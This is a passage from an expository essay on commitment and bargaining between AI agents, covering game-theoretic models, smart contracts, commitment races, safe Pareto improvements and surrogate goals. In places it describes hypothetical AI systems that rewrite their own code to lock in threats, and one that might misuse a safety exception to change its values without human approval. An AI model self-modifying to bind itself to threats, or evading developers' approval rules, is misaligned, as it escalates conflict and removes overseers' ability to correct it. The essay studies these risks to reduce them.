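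All this depends on proof that no other copy of the information survives, and the hardware can provide that proof only for data that never left it. Researchers have also extracted secrets from such processors by measuring the timing of memory operations or by exploiting how they run instructions ahead of time. Anyone who obtained the signing key could forge proof that a machine was running the promised code. The risk is greatest when the agent's operator has the machine, because the operator may profit from breaking the commitment.

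### Promised payments and honest advice

Commitments to pay can make advice more believable. A shopkeeper who promises a refund for defective goods has less reason to recommend them. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (Geffner, 2026) studies an informed adviser and a less informed decision-maker. Before the adviser learns the facts, either may promise to pay the other, or to destroy money, depending on the facts and the decision.

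One of his examples can be told as a sale in a shop where half the goods are defective. The shopkeeper earns 4 from any sale. The customer gains 4 by buying a sound item, 2 by declining a defective one, and nothing otherwise. Without promises, the customer always buys, so on average the shopkeeper earns 4 and the customer gains 2.

Now both make promises at the same time. If the customer buys a defective item, the shopkeeper will destroy 5 of his own money and the customer will destroy 12 of his. The shopkeeper then recommends only sound items and the customer follows his advice, so neither destroys anything. The customer's average gain rises to 3, but the shopkeeper's falls to 2, and the total drops from 6 to 5.

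The customer's promise works much like a threat because it makes buying without reliable advice so dangerous that he would rather not buy at all. The shopkeeper therefore needs a way to make his advice believable. The outcome also depends on both of them expecting the advice to become useless if either drops his promise. In another equilibrium, the total stays at 6.

In general, the order of the promises matters:

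| Who commits first | Worst equilibrium | Is a fully efficient equilibrium always possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (simultaneous) | Can be worse than without promises | No |
| The adviser | Total as high as from the best fixed decision | No |
| The decision-maker | Can be worse than without promises | Yes |

So even when promises are free to make and always binding, they can reduce the total gain. Geffner also assumes that someone verifies the facts afterwards and that each side can promise any amount. On a blockchain, verifying the facts would often require an oracle, and each side could promise only as much money as it could lock up.

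### Who can change a contract

Developers can make a smart contract's rules replaceable, although Landis and Schwartzbach write that nobody can alter a contract after deployment, including its creators. To be able to fix mistakes, developers often publish a contract that passes every call to a second one, which an administrator can replace. Whoever holds the administrator's key can rewrite the rules while the money stays at the same address. A rival therefore has to look for such a key as well as read the current rules. If the administrator can act only after a delay, the rival at least gets a warning.

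The people who run the network can also override a contract. In 2016, an investment fund called The DAO, which ran as a smart contract on Ethereum, raised about $150 million worth of ether. Its code paid out a withdrawal before reducing the account's balance, so an attacker could withdraw the same money repeatedly. That June, an attacker used this flaw to move about 3.6 million ether, then worth some $50 million, into an offshoot of the fund where the code held it for several weeks. In July, before the attacker could spend it, most of the network adopted new software with a one-off exception that transferred the ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. A minority kept the original rules, and their version survives as Ethereum Classic.

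A smart contract therefore binds its maker only while most of the network keeps applying the rules. Users are very unlikely to split a network over one company's forfeited deposit. They would have a much stronger reason to split it if a contract were about to destroy a large share of everyone's money, so a rival might doubt the largest threats most.

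## Whether cheap commitment leads to more conflict

Smart contracts and self-modification could make commitment much easier for AI agents than it was for the governments and firms that Schelling studied. If both sides commit to incompatible demands, they lose the gains from an agreement. Economists have modelled how often this should happen, and their answers depend on whether commitments can fail, what they cost, and what each side knows when it commits.

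### Demands that may turn out to be binding

*A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford, 1982) formalizes Schelling's account of bargaining. Two players announce demands before they know how much they would lose by backing down. Each then learns her own loss, but not the other's, and decides whether to back down.

*Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) gives a real case of this uncertainty. The activist Anna Hazare and the Indian government made incompatible demands about an anti-corruption bill, and neither could be sure how the public would react. Hazare won so much support that retreating would have badly damaged his credibility. The government had less to lose and backed down. In this case, both sides could see from rallies and opinion polls who was more firmly committed.

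Dutta therefore also studies a version in which both players' costs of backing down become public before either has to concede. Two players divide a pie of size 1. Each has a probability q of being stuck, which means backing down would cost her more than the whole pie. Otherwise she can back down at no cost. If their demands are incompatible and both are stuck, they get nothing.

Suppose q is 0.3 and each player plans to demand half. Player 1 considers demanding 0.99 instead:

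- With probability 0.21, only she is stuck. Player 2 gives way and she gets 0.99.
- With probability 0.7, she isn't stuck, so she can at least accept the half that player 2 left her.
- With probability 0.09, both are stuck and she gets nothing.

Player 1's expected payoff is at least 0.56, so she prefers the gamble to a guaranteed half, and player 2 can reason the same way. Dutta shows that whenever q is below one half, every equilibrium involves some risk of conflict. If q were 0.7, demanding 0.99 would bring player 1 at most 0.40, so an even split could last.

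A high q does not guarantee an even split, though. If player 2 demands nearly everything, player 1 gains almost nothing from a modest demand, so she may as well demand nearly everything too. For any q, therefore, there is an equilibrium in which conflict occurs with probability q², which is 81 per cent at q = 0.9.

### How a small cost can make conflict likelier

In *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008) let each player decide whether to attempt a commitment, at a small cost c. They rule out any strategy that does worse than some alternative no matter what the other player does, then repeat this with the remaining strategies. This method does not require the players to guess each other's plans correctly.

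If attempts to commit never fail, three outcomes survive. In two of them, one player gets everything, and in the third, conflict is highly probable. If each attempt succeeds with probability q below 1, only one outcome survives, and conflict occurs in it with probability q².

A simplified version shows why. Suppose two uncommitted players split the pie evenly, while an uncommitted player who faces a committed one accepts whatever is left. Paying to commit to half or less is pointless, because a player who waits does at least as well without the cost. A player who commits should therefore demand more than half. If the other player does this too, they clash however large the demands are, so she might as well demand everything. With c = 0.01 and attempts that never fail, the players face this game:

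| | Player 2 waits | Player 2 demands everything |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 waits** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.99 |
| **Player 1 demands everything** | 0.99, 0 | −0.01, −0.01 |

As in Chicken, each player wants to be the only one who commits. They may settle on one of the two outcomes where only one commits. Otherwise each randomises, demanding everything 98 per cent of the time, so they clash in 96 per cent of cases.

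Now suppose each attempt succeeds only with probability q, independently of the other. If player 2 attempts to commit and succeeds, player 1 gets nothing whether or not she is committed, so her own attempt loses her only the cost c. If his attempt fails and hers succeeds, she gets the whole pie instead of half. Her attempt therefore raises her expected payoff by q(1 − q)/2, minus c. If player 2 waits, her attempt raises it by more, q/2 minus c. The same holds for player 2, so if c is below q(1 − q)/2, each player does better by attempting to commit, whatever the other does.

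| Chance that an attempt succeeds (q) | Chance of conflict (q²) | Each player's payoff before costs | Both attempt if c is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.495 | 0.045 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 0.095 | 0.045 |

Both players would get 0.5 if neither tried to commit, so their situation resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma. They do worse as commitment becomes more reliable.

A small cost of commitment can encourage conflict. If commitment is free and certain, both players can commit to exactly half, and then neither can demand more without causing a clash. With a small cost, a player who expects the other to demand only half would rather save the money by not committing and accept the rest, so this arrangement breaks down. Miettinen and Vanberg (2023), in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, note that a small cost can make an impasse considerably more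 likely than it is in Crawford's model. When the cost c is exactly zero, Ellingsen and Miettinen get similar results, but only by also ruling out strategies that are never better than an alternative and sometimes worse.

### Models in which agreement survives

Dutta objects that Ellingsen and Miettinen fix a commitment's chance of success in advance, regardless of how greedy the demand is. In both his own model and the one with known costs, a greedy demand is risky because it leaves the rival with little to lose by holding firm. If both players face the same cost of backing down, a player who demands much more than her rival is more likely to give way, so each wants to make the smaller demand.

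Dutta finds that this pressure rules out conflict in equilibrium when the players face the same uncertain cost, which can range from zero to more than the value of the whole pie. The result assumes that each player learns the cost with a slight error. If the players have separate costs, conflict also disappears when high costs are likely enough.

An agent that backs its demand with a deposit resembles the players in Dutta's model, because a rival with little left to lose will challenge the demand. An agent that has deleted its ability to back down is closer to the one in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model. The edit may fail, perhaps because someone restores a backup, but if it holds, it binds the agent to a demand for 90 per cent as firmly as to a demand for 60 per cent. Self-modification therefore seems more dangerous than a deposit.

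When both sides know from the start how much each would lose by backing down, as in Muthoo's model, commitment affects who gets what but need not waste anything. Two papers published in 2009, one by Renou and one by Bade, Haeringer and Renou, give a more general result. As Chlaß and Miettinen summarise it, if commitments are free, certain to succeed and permanent, every equilibrium of the original game is still an equilibrium outcome once players can commit. Each player can commit to the action she would have taken anyway, and the other player then has no reason to change his action because he faces the same choice as before.

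So cheap commitment doesn't have to destroy a good agreement, but it doesn't make one more likely either. Bad equilibria also survive. The result is fragile too, since a cost of just 0.01 eliminated the even split in the example above.

The risk of conflict also depends on how long commitments last. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015) models players who take turns making offers and can commit to a minimum share for one round at a time. The player making the offer doesn't need to commit, because she can see the other player's minimum and match it. The other player sets his minimum as high as she will tolerate, and they agree at once. If both value a payoff one round later at 90 per cent of its present worth, and many rounds are possible, the player who makes the first offer gets about 47 per cent, compared with about 53 per cent without commitments. Miettinen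 and Perea say that waste would return if commitments also bound players in later rounds. An agent that renews its minimum every round is therefore less likely to cause a breakdown than one that makes a permanent edit.

Miettinen and Vanberg extend the theory to larger groups, where each member can try to commit to rejecting any proposal that gives her less than a chosen share. If everyone must consent, there is always an equilibrium with wasteful delay, and efficient equilibria exist only if commitments are reliable enough and the group is small enough. But if a proposal can pass even when one member rejects it, every equilibrium is efficient. A member who demands too much risks being left out of the deal, so members compete to be included. Two agents that need each other's consent can't benefit from this competition, but a large market of agents might.

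### Dividing twelve euros

The most encouraging evidence for cheap commitment comes from an experiment by Chlaß and Miettinen, in which 288 students in Jena played 16 rounds of dividing 12 euros, with a new partner each time. When the responder alone or both players could first commit to a minimum share, pairs divided the money almost evenly, and they wasted almost nothing in the late rounds.

No responder committed to demanding 10 euros, but seven proposers in the ordinary ultimatum game claimed 10 euros or more, 39 times in total, so the students were not simply averse to greed. When both players could commit, proposers also committed, although in theory they should have waited and offered whatever the responder demanded.

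By the end, when only the responder could commit, agreement was about 21 percentage points more likely than in the ordinary game. When both players could commit, it was about 26 points more likely.

Chlaß and Miettinen found that a general dislike of unequal outcomes could not explain this pattern, since it should have restrained proposers in the ordinary game just as much. They explain it instead by the options that players leave each other. A responder who demands 10 euros leaves the proposer no chance of an equal share, which invites retaliation, while one who demands 6 protects herself and still leaves the proposer a fair deal.

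The commitments in this experiment were free and never failed, so it tests the conditions of the 2009 result, under which an even split can survive, not those under which Ellingsen and Miettinen predict frequent conflict. It shows that people are good at finding a fair agreement when theory allows one.

Programs without a shared standard of fairness may be worse at this, since they would have no reason to expect each other to punish greed. The students also had 16 rounds to learn, while two agents with a large dispute might meet only once.

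Another experiment makes it less certain that people would avoid a clash if they could see it coming. Chlaß and Miettinen describe a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues in which responders chose a minimum share and a penalty they would pay for accepting less. Some responders learned what the proposer had committed to before choosing, but this did not change the commitments they made.

### Commitment races

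In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo argued that AI agents might rush to bind themselves before they understand what they are doing. His argument concerns agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences. He calls them both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and they themselves give in to threats they believe. Such an agent therefore gains by committing before it learns what others have committed to. A *commitment race* is a situation in which each side has this incentive.

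All the agents would do better if they first learned more about the world and each other, but each gains individually by committing earlier, when it knows less. Kokotajlo uses this to answer the objection that an intelligent agent would foresee the danger of committing too early. The agent may be intelligent eventually, but the race to commit pushes it to make its most important decisions before then.

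In his main example, two AI systems each modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying slightly differently. One treats any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as unfair, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into a war.

The Nash solution and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution are two standard definitions of a fair bargain, and they can lead to quite different divisions. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units of computing power. A can use all of it, but B has no use for more than 50 units. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, because each then gets two thirds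 of the most it could use. If A insists on 67 and B on 50, each sees the other as a bully, although each is asking only for a share that is fair under one of the two definitions.

Kokotajlo gives several reasons why AI could make such races worse than they are among people:

- An AI system could adopt a devastating commitment just by changing its code.
- It could more easily make others believe the commitment.
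- Some AI systems may be harder to retaliate against, so they have less to fear from making threats.
- Concern for reputation may restrain them less. A threat may be so severe that giving in is better even if it invites more threats, or the target may not expect to meet anyone else who would exploit its weakness.

He adds that people do make brutal threats and get into destructive fights, especially where no authority can stop them. He doesn't present disaster as the default outcome, and describes his claims as strong but weakly held.

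The incentive he describes exists, at least in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, where both players try to commit although both would prefer that neither did. His second reason is weaker, because an agent can change its code quickly but will find it much harder to prove that it can't change it back. An agent that expects others to doubt its commitment has less reason to rush into one.

A reply from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argues that agents have no need to rush. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.) According to the reply, an agent only has to choose its commitment before it reads the other side's, and it can refuse to look until it has thought the matter through. If both agents do this, neither can gain by threatening the other, because each will have fixed its own position before it learns of the threat.

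The reply also proposes making punishments proportionate, so that a small misjudgement does not ruin both sides. Suppose each agent commits to taking 51 per cent of a pie and to destroying anything the other takes above 49 per cent, plus half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. The demands overlap by 2 points, and each agent ends up with 47 per cent. Under the same rule, if each agent demanded 60 per cent, each would end up with 20 per cent, and if each demanded two thirds, nothing would remain. The rule therefore works only if the agents' ideas of a fair share are already close.

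Within four days, the reply's author reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its policy to yield to any rival that became immovable without knowing about the exception. If agents adopt such exceptions, they again benefit from blindly making themselves immovable, and the race resumes. The exception can still seem harmless, because a rival that didn't know about it can't have been encouraged by it.

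One commenter answered that refusing an immovable rival can still discourage agents from becoming immovable, if they can guess in general terms that others will refuse. That may be right, but it depends on how well agents anticipate each other before either has looked at the other. The reply gives good reason to doubt that agents would have to commit hastily, but it doesn't show that agents with plenty of time would choose compatible demands.

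### Locking in before the other side can check

A model of AI bargaining from June 2026 describes the period before an agreement in more detail. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each commit to a single program that bargains for them. The model defines T as the first time both agents know which program the other has committed to. After T, the programs compare their demands. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource. Otherwise, each agent does whatever its program prescribes for a failed negotiation, such as walking away or starting a fight.

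Most of the important decisions come before T. At any moment, an agent can do one of three things:

- It can make a *partial commitment*, which limits the programs it may later choose without picking one. It might rule out accepting less than 50 per cent, for example, or hand its remaining choices to a successor.
- It can open or close an *information channel* through which it learns what the other agent has committed to.
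- It can prepare, for instance by thinking longer or by developing better ways to prove its commitments.

Alice might protect herself by closing the channel through which she would see Bob's commitments. Suppose she wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet prove her commitment to it. Bob may be tempted to lock in a high demand now, hoping she will see it and adjust. He has less reason to try if he knows she can't see it. But Bob might close his channel too, and then each could lock in a program without seeing the other's.

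The agents in the model need not reach an equilibrium, so they can end up in clashes that both would have avoided with better information. All commitments in the model are fully credible, and it leaves out reputation and the choices of human developers. It describes how a race could unfold but does not estimate how likely one is.

In its April 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between powerful AI systems, gives the example of two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either sees that the other has.

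Larger demands make the race to lock in more attractive, because they leave less for the side that waits. Suppose that two uncommitted AIs would split the resource evenly, that each can lock in a demand for 60 per cent, and that an AI that sees a lock-in in time accepts the remaining 40 per cent. If both lock in, neither gets anything. Locking in then gains an AI 10 points if the other hasn't done so, and loses it 40 if the other has. It is worthwhile only if the chance of an unseen lock-in by the other side is below 20 per cent. If both AIs would demand 90 per cent instead, locking in could gain 40 points and lose only 10, so it is worthwhile unless that chance is above 80 per cent.

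The AIs might avoid a clash by promising to drop the 60 per cent demand if the other side has made an incompatible demand. The Center points out that an AI may avoid making this promise, because a rival that knew about the promise could make a high demand and wait for the AI to back down.

### Cost, reliability, speed and visibility

AI could change several features of commitment at once, and these features affect conflict differently. The simplified version of Ellingsen and Miettinen's model lets us change one feature while holding the others fixed.

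If attempts to commit succeed half the time, both players make one whenever it costs less than 12.5 per cent of the pie. Lowering the cost from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent therefore doesn't change the chance of conflict. Between 12.5 and 25 per cent, a player wants to try only if the other probably won't, and above 25 per cent neither tries. So cheaper commitment is dangerous mainly where high costs have kept players from trying to commit at all.

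With c = 0.01, raising the success rate of commitment attempts from 50 to 90 per cent more than triples the chance of conflict. Trying to commit against a rival who is sure to try stops being worthwhile only above a success rate of about 98 per cent. One player may then let the other take everything, or both may randomise and probably clash. An agent that fixes the last few weaknesses in its commitment could therefore push its rival into giving way, but most of the improvements before that point make conflict more likely.

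Faster commitment makes clashes more likely when verification doesn't speed up to match. A clash in the 60 per cent example requires each AI to lock in before it has seen the other do so. Suppose each AI is equally likely to be ready to lock in at any moment in a ten-hour period, and verification takes an hour. The AIs will then be ready within an hour of each other, and clash, 19 per cent of the time. If everything, including verification, happened ten times as fast, the figure would be the same. But if a race shortened the period to two hours and verification still took one, the figure would rise to 75 per cent.

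Conflict disappears from the model if player 2 can see whether player 1's attempt to commit succeeded before deciding whether to make his own. Player 2 then gives way if the attempt succeeded and tries to commit himself if it failed. The table leaves out the small amount each attempt subtracts from a player's payoff.

| Success rate | Payoffs if neither sees the other's attempt | Payoffs if player 2 sees player 1's result first |
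|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.375 and 0.375 | 0.625 and 0.375 |
| 90% | 0.095 and 0.095 | 0.905 and 0.095 |

Player 1 gains everything that conflict would have destroyed, while player 2 gets the same as before. He therefore has little reason to check whether she is committed, except to avoid a useless attempt at commitment himself. To give him a stronger reason, she would have to demand less than everything. If she demanded 0.9 and he could see that she was committed, he would get 0.1 by giving way instead of risking a clash.

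## Conditional commitments designed to limit the damage

A bargainer can make a *conditional commitment*, whose content depends on what the other side has committed to, rather than a commitment to a fixed demand. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces the idea to Schelling's 1956 essay on how bargainers win. Several later designs use conditional commitments to make clashes rarer or less harmful.

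### Refusing with a set probability

Suppose two agents are dividing 10 units. One thinks 5 each is fair, but the other demands 6. Accepting would reward the demand, while refusing would leave both with nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, proposed accepting with a probability just under 5/6. At 82 per cent, the demander expects 0.82 × 6, or 4.92, which is slightly less than the 5 it could have had by asking for half. For any demand x above 5, the agent accepts with a probability just under 5/x.

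An honest disagreement does much less damage under this rule than it would under a policy of flat refusal. In Kokotajlo's story of two AI systems with different definitions of a fair bargain, A insists on about 67 of 100 units, while B thinks A deserves 50. Under this rule, B would accept A's demand almost three quarters of the time, so they would clash in about one case in four.

B can accept more often if a breakdown leaves the demander worse off than getting nothing. In the division of 10 units, suppose the demander loses 10 if the talks fail. If B accepts the demand for 6 with probability p, the demander expects 6p − 10(1 − p), which is below 5 whenever p is below 15/16. B can therefore deter the demand by refusing slightly more than one time in sixteen.

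The main objection is that the two sides may keep disagreeing about what is fair. If an agent revises its idea of fairness after repeated breakdowns, a rival can exploit it by making the same demand until the agent gives way. If neither side ever revises its idea, two sincere agents will keep losing deals. Their views may also be far apart, especially in a dispute over many issues. An agent that thinks 5 is fair will refuse a demand for 9 about 44 per cent of the time.

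The rule also has to be credible. Once the demand for 6 has arrived, the agent would get 4 by accepting and nothing by refusing, so it has a reason to ignore the random draw. A rival can't infer much about the probability from a single answer, so it would need to read the agent's code and know that the random number came from a source the agent doesn't control.

### Keeping the bargaining but reducing the harm

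A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in how agents bargain that leaves no side worse off, however they would otherwise have bargained. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022 for people who act through delegates. The two sides don't have to agree on what is fair, or even on what would happen without the change.

Suppose two companies' AI delegates play the Chicken game from the first section. Each delegate either demands a contract or yields, and backs a demand with sabotage. If both demand, each company loses 10. If the delegates backed their demands with public announcements instead, each company would lose only 0.5 when both demand. But neither company would give up sabotage unilaterally, because a delegate with sabotage beats one with announcements.

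The companies can jointly instruct their delegates to use only announcements, and to treat a clash as if each company would still lose 10. The delegates then face the same choice as before, so they should demand and yield exactly as they would have. If they would have randomised as in the third equilibrium, they still clash in one meeting out of a hundred, but the average loss falls from 0.1 to 0.005. If they would have clashed every time, the average loss falls from 10 to 0.5.

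The instruction to treat a clash as a loss of 10 is essential. A delegate that used the true figure of 0.5 would always demand, since yielding to a demand loses 1. With both delegates demanding, each company would lose 0.5 in every meeting, five times the original average. Making clashes less harmful can therefore increase losses if the bargainers respond to the change.

*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) sets out two assumptions behind this kind of comparison. First, removing an option that is always worse than another doesn't change how the agents play. Second, agents play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs. These assumptions make it unnecessary to predict which equilibrium the agents will reach, a problem that Oesterheld and Conitzer consider unsolved and probably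 unsolvable. The assumptions are plausible for a delegate that considers only the payoffs in its instructions, but less so for one that knows the real stakes and may reason about them.

Each company also has to believe that the other's delegate is acting on the false figure. Sauerberg and Oesterheld argue in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) that this requires a great deal of insight into how the delegate decides, and that such insight seems unattainable when the people with a stake in the outcome make the decisions themselves.

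### Promises that others can check afterwards

Sauerberg and Oesterheld study promises that an observer can check by watching what the players do. In their main example, melting ice opens a seaway between two countries. Each can claim the disputed part of it by sending its navy or making an announcement.

Before acting, each country writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers together. They have already promised what they will do for each possible result.

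| Papers | Payoffs if the countries had acted this way | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "announcement" | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| First says "navy", second "announcement" | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both say "navy" | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Every payoff under the agreement is 0.6 times the old one, plus 2. This change of scale doesn't affect which gambles a country prefers, so each has the same reasons to write "navy" as it had to send its navy. (Sauerberg and Oesterheld list −5.5 for the last row, but their formula gives −4.)

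The improvement is possible because together the countries have options that neither would use alone. A country that claimed the whole seaway by itself would face international outrage. If both claim all of it and only one sends its navy, that country gets 8 and the other gets −1. A lottery that favours the first country two times out of three gives them 5 and 2 on average. When "navy" is written on both papers, a coin toss decides between joint control and war, which gives each country an average of −4.

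Courts or concern for reputation could enforce these promises, and the countries could use a public source of random numbers for the lotteries. But if the coin toss requires war, both countries would rather drop the agreement and share the seaway. If they expect to do that, writing "navy" becomes less risky, so both have more reason to write it. The agreement therefore has to bind them even when both want to cancel it.

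Sauerberg and Oesterheld also consider players who can prove what they would have done by default. If all the players can do this and can jointly commit to act on that information, a safe Pareto improvement exists whenever default play might lead to an outcome that they could improve for one player without hurting another. Such proof is difficult to give, though much easier for a program than for a government.

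### How often such improvements exist

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) measures how often each method works in random two-player games, using 50,000 games of each size from three to nine options per player. In the table, a *token game* is an exchange of meaningless choices, like the countries' pieces of paper, with promises attached to each result.

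| Method | An improvement exists | Only one player can gain | Both can gain and prefer the same improvement | Both can gain but prefer different ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegates with altered goals | 6.4% | 0% | 6.2% | 0.2% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| Token game, players can destroy their own money | 10.6% | 2.6% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| Token game, players can pay each other | 46.3% | 33.0% | 4.9% | 8.4% |

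Payments make the biggest difference, but in 71 per cent of the games where they make an improvement possible, only one player can gain. The other player has no reason to object but little reason to make an effort. When both can gain, they usually want different improvements, so they have a new dispute to settle. Delegates with altered goals rarely cause this problem, but they help in far fewer games.

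Real disputes differ from randomly generated payoff tables, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often companies or governments could use these methods. The comparison between methods is more informative, because the gap between payments and the other methods is large and Sauerberg and Oesterheld found a similar pattern when they drew the payoffs from a different distribution.

They also describe a method that works in almost any game where the players' total payoff can vary. Suppose two drivers play a version of Chicken in which a crash gives each of them −9 and every other outcome gives them a total of 6. The drivers agree to play a token game first, then both swerve in reality whatever they chose, and finally make payments that leave each with the payoff for the token result. If both choose "dare" in the token game, each has to give up 12, and an outsider receives the 24.

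The drivers sell the right to this money in advance. If the buyer expects each driver to choose "dare" one time in six, the right is worth 24/36, or two thirds of a unit. Each driver therefore gains a third of a unit, no car crashes, and a clash in the token game is still as bad for the drivers as a real one. The buyer profits from a clash and would like to provoke one, but Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the buyer cannot influence the drivers.

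### Programs that renegotiate

Programs that read each other can look for an improvement even if their owners chose them separately. DiGiovanni and colleagues propose *renegotiation programs*, each of which contains an ordinary program as its default:

1. Check whether the other program also renegotiates. If it doesn't, run the default.
2. Work out what the two defaults would do against each other.
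3. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, carry it out.
4. Otherwise, do what the defaults would have done.

In the meeting example from the section on threats between programs, "always slot 1" and "always slot 2" leave both owners with nothing. If both programs propose slot 3 whenever this happens, each owner gets 1.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that an owner never expects to lose by adding renegotiation to her program if she is certain that nobody will punish her for it. Unless two programs agree on an improvement, each must treat the other as it would treat the other's default program. A rival program that yields to stubborn programs but stands firm against those that renegotiate would break this condition. The condition is reasonable to assume if owners have no particular reason to write such a program, but a rival owner who wants to discourage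 fallbacks has a reason.

The programs also have to propose the same improvement, which could restart the original dispute. To avoid this, each program can list several outcomes it would accept, and a shared rule picks one that is on both lists. A program's list can depend on the other program's list, so the program can hold out for its owner's favourite outcome against a rival that would agree to it and offer a fallback to a rival that wouldn't.

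With lists of this kind, each owner can secure at least the lowest payoff she would get in any efficient outcome, meaning one where neither side can gain without the other losing. This also assumes that nobody will punish her for listing the fallback. In Chicken, the guaranteed payoff is −1, so a clash can no longer leave a driver with −10. The guaranteed payoff can still be poor, though. If two players are dividing a pie, giving all of it to either one is efficient, so each is guaranteed only zero.

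The fallback doesn't raise the rival's payoff above the rival's guaranteed minimum, unless the rival would have received more anyway. This limits what the rival can gain by refusing better offers.

### The incentive to hold out

Limiting the damage from a clash can encourage owners to demand more. In the meeting example, owner 1 did better to insist on slot 1 only if r, the chance that owner 2's program was adaptive, was above 1/3. If a clash now leads to slot 3, insisting gives her 3r + (1 − r), or 1 + 2r. Whenever r is above zero, that is more than the 1 she would get by conceding.

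An owner who would have conceded therefore insists. If both owners insist, each gets 1, whereas if one had conceded, the other would have received 3. Renegotiation is safe for any given pair of default programs, but it can leave an owner worse off by changing which defaults the owners choose.

A safe Pareto improvement could encourage the other side to raise its demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks, and expects agents to accept such an improvement only if their participation doesn't have this effect. One possible test is whether an agent would make the same demands if its counterpart refused to take part. A stricter test is whether it would have made the same demands without expecting the counterpart to take part. The Center hasn't settled which test agents would need to pass.

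Both tests concern what an agent would have done in other circumstances, which is hard to establish even with readable code. The code might show that the agent's demand is fixed at 60 per cent, but not whether its owner chose 60 because she expected a failed negotiation to do little damage. A record of her demands from before anyone proposed the improvement would be better evidence.

### Surrogate goals

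Tobias Baumann proposed in 2017 that an AI system could adopt a *surrogate goal* to draw threats away from its principal. For example, the system could start to care whether a threatener burns a certain amount of their own money. An extortionist can then threaten to burn that money rather than to attack the principal.

Suppose a threatener demands 4 from an AI system's principal, and carrying out the attack would lose the threatener 1 and the principal 10. The AI system gives in 80 per cent of the time, and the threatener always attacks when it refuses. The threatener then expects to gain 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 3, and the principal expects to lose 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2.

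If the threatener would lose 0.9 by burning the money, and the system gives in to this threat just as often, the threatener's expected payoff is 3.02, which gives it a slight reason to switch. The principal's expected loss falls to 3.2 because a refusal now leads only to burnt money. The principal still pays the extortionist as often as before, so a surrogate goal reduces the damage from failed threats but does not prevent successful ones.

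The threatener has to find the substitute threat at least as good as the original. If the system gave in to the money threat only 70 per cent of the time, the threatener would expect a payoff of 2.53 and go back to threatening an attack. If the system gave in more often than before, it would invite more threats. Even an exact match may fail with a threatener who wants to weaken the principal or frighten others who don't have surrogate goals.

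The added goal must also be credible. The principal doesn't care about the threatener's money, so it will want to override the system when a threat arrives and keep the 4. A threatener who expects this will threaten the principal directly. Outsiders must therefore be able to verify the goal, and the principal must not be able to remove it easily. These requirements raise the same difficulties as any other self-modification. Researchers have begun to test whether language models can respond to surrogate threats as they would to real ones.

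The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that the system only needs a policy of conceding to substitute threats as readily as to the originals, not a broad change of values. But the order may matter. If the system adopts the surrogate goal before setting its bargaining position, it will take into account what it could lose if a threat fails. Setting its position first gives it a reason to be too stubborn, because it knows that later threats will target something it doesn't yet care about.

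Safety rules could also prevent an AI system from adopting a surrogate goal. The Center imagines developers who forbid a system to change its values without human approval. If the system couldn't reach any humans during a conflict, it couldn't adopt the goal. The Center suggests an exception for this case, but developers would have to weigh the benefit against the risk that a system misuses the exception to make other changes to its values.

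### Revealing secrets only to a committed partner

The designs so far reduce the harm from incompatible commitments, but bargaining can also fail because one side has private information. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) study agents that can prove a secret to a rival and make the disclosure depend on the rival's commitments.

In their example, two countries are close to war over a territory. Country 1 offers a split, and if country 2 rejects it, they fight. Only country 2 knows whether its army is strong. Suppose the territory is worth 1, a war would do 0.1 of damage to each side, and country 2 would win with probability 0.7 if strong and 0.3 if weak. A strong country 2 will then accept no less than 0.6, while a weak one will accept as little as 0.2.

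If country 1 offers 0.6, it keeps 0.4. If it offers 0.2, it keeps 0.8 when country 2 is weak, but when country 2 is strong they go to war and country 1 expects 0.2. The low offer is better for country 1 if country 2 has more than a one-in-three chance of being weak. A strong country 2 then has to fight, although both would have preferred a deal at, say, 0.65.

Country 2 could invite inspectors to confirm its strength, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences. The weak point is equally likely to be in either of two places, and country 1 would lose more from attacking the wrong place than it would gain from attacking the right one, so it would attack the weak point only if an inspection revealed the location. Country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the war goes ahead.

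A conditional commitment removes this obstacle. Country 2 can use a program that reveals everything if the other program is committed to offering 0.65 to a strong opponent and to never attacking the weak point, and nothing otherwise.

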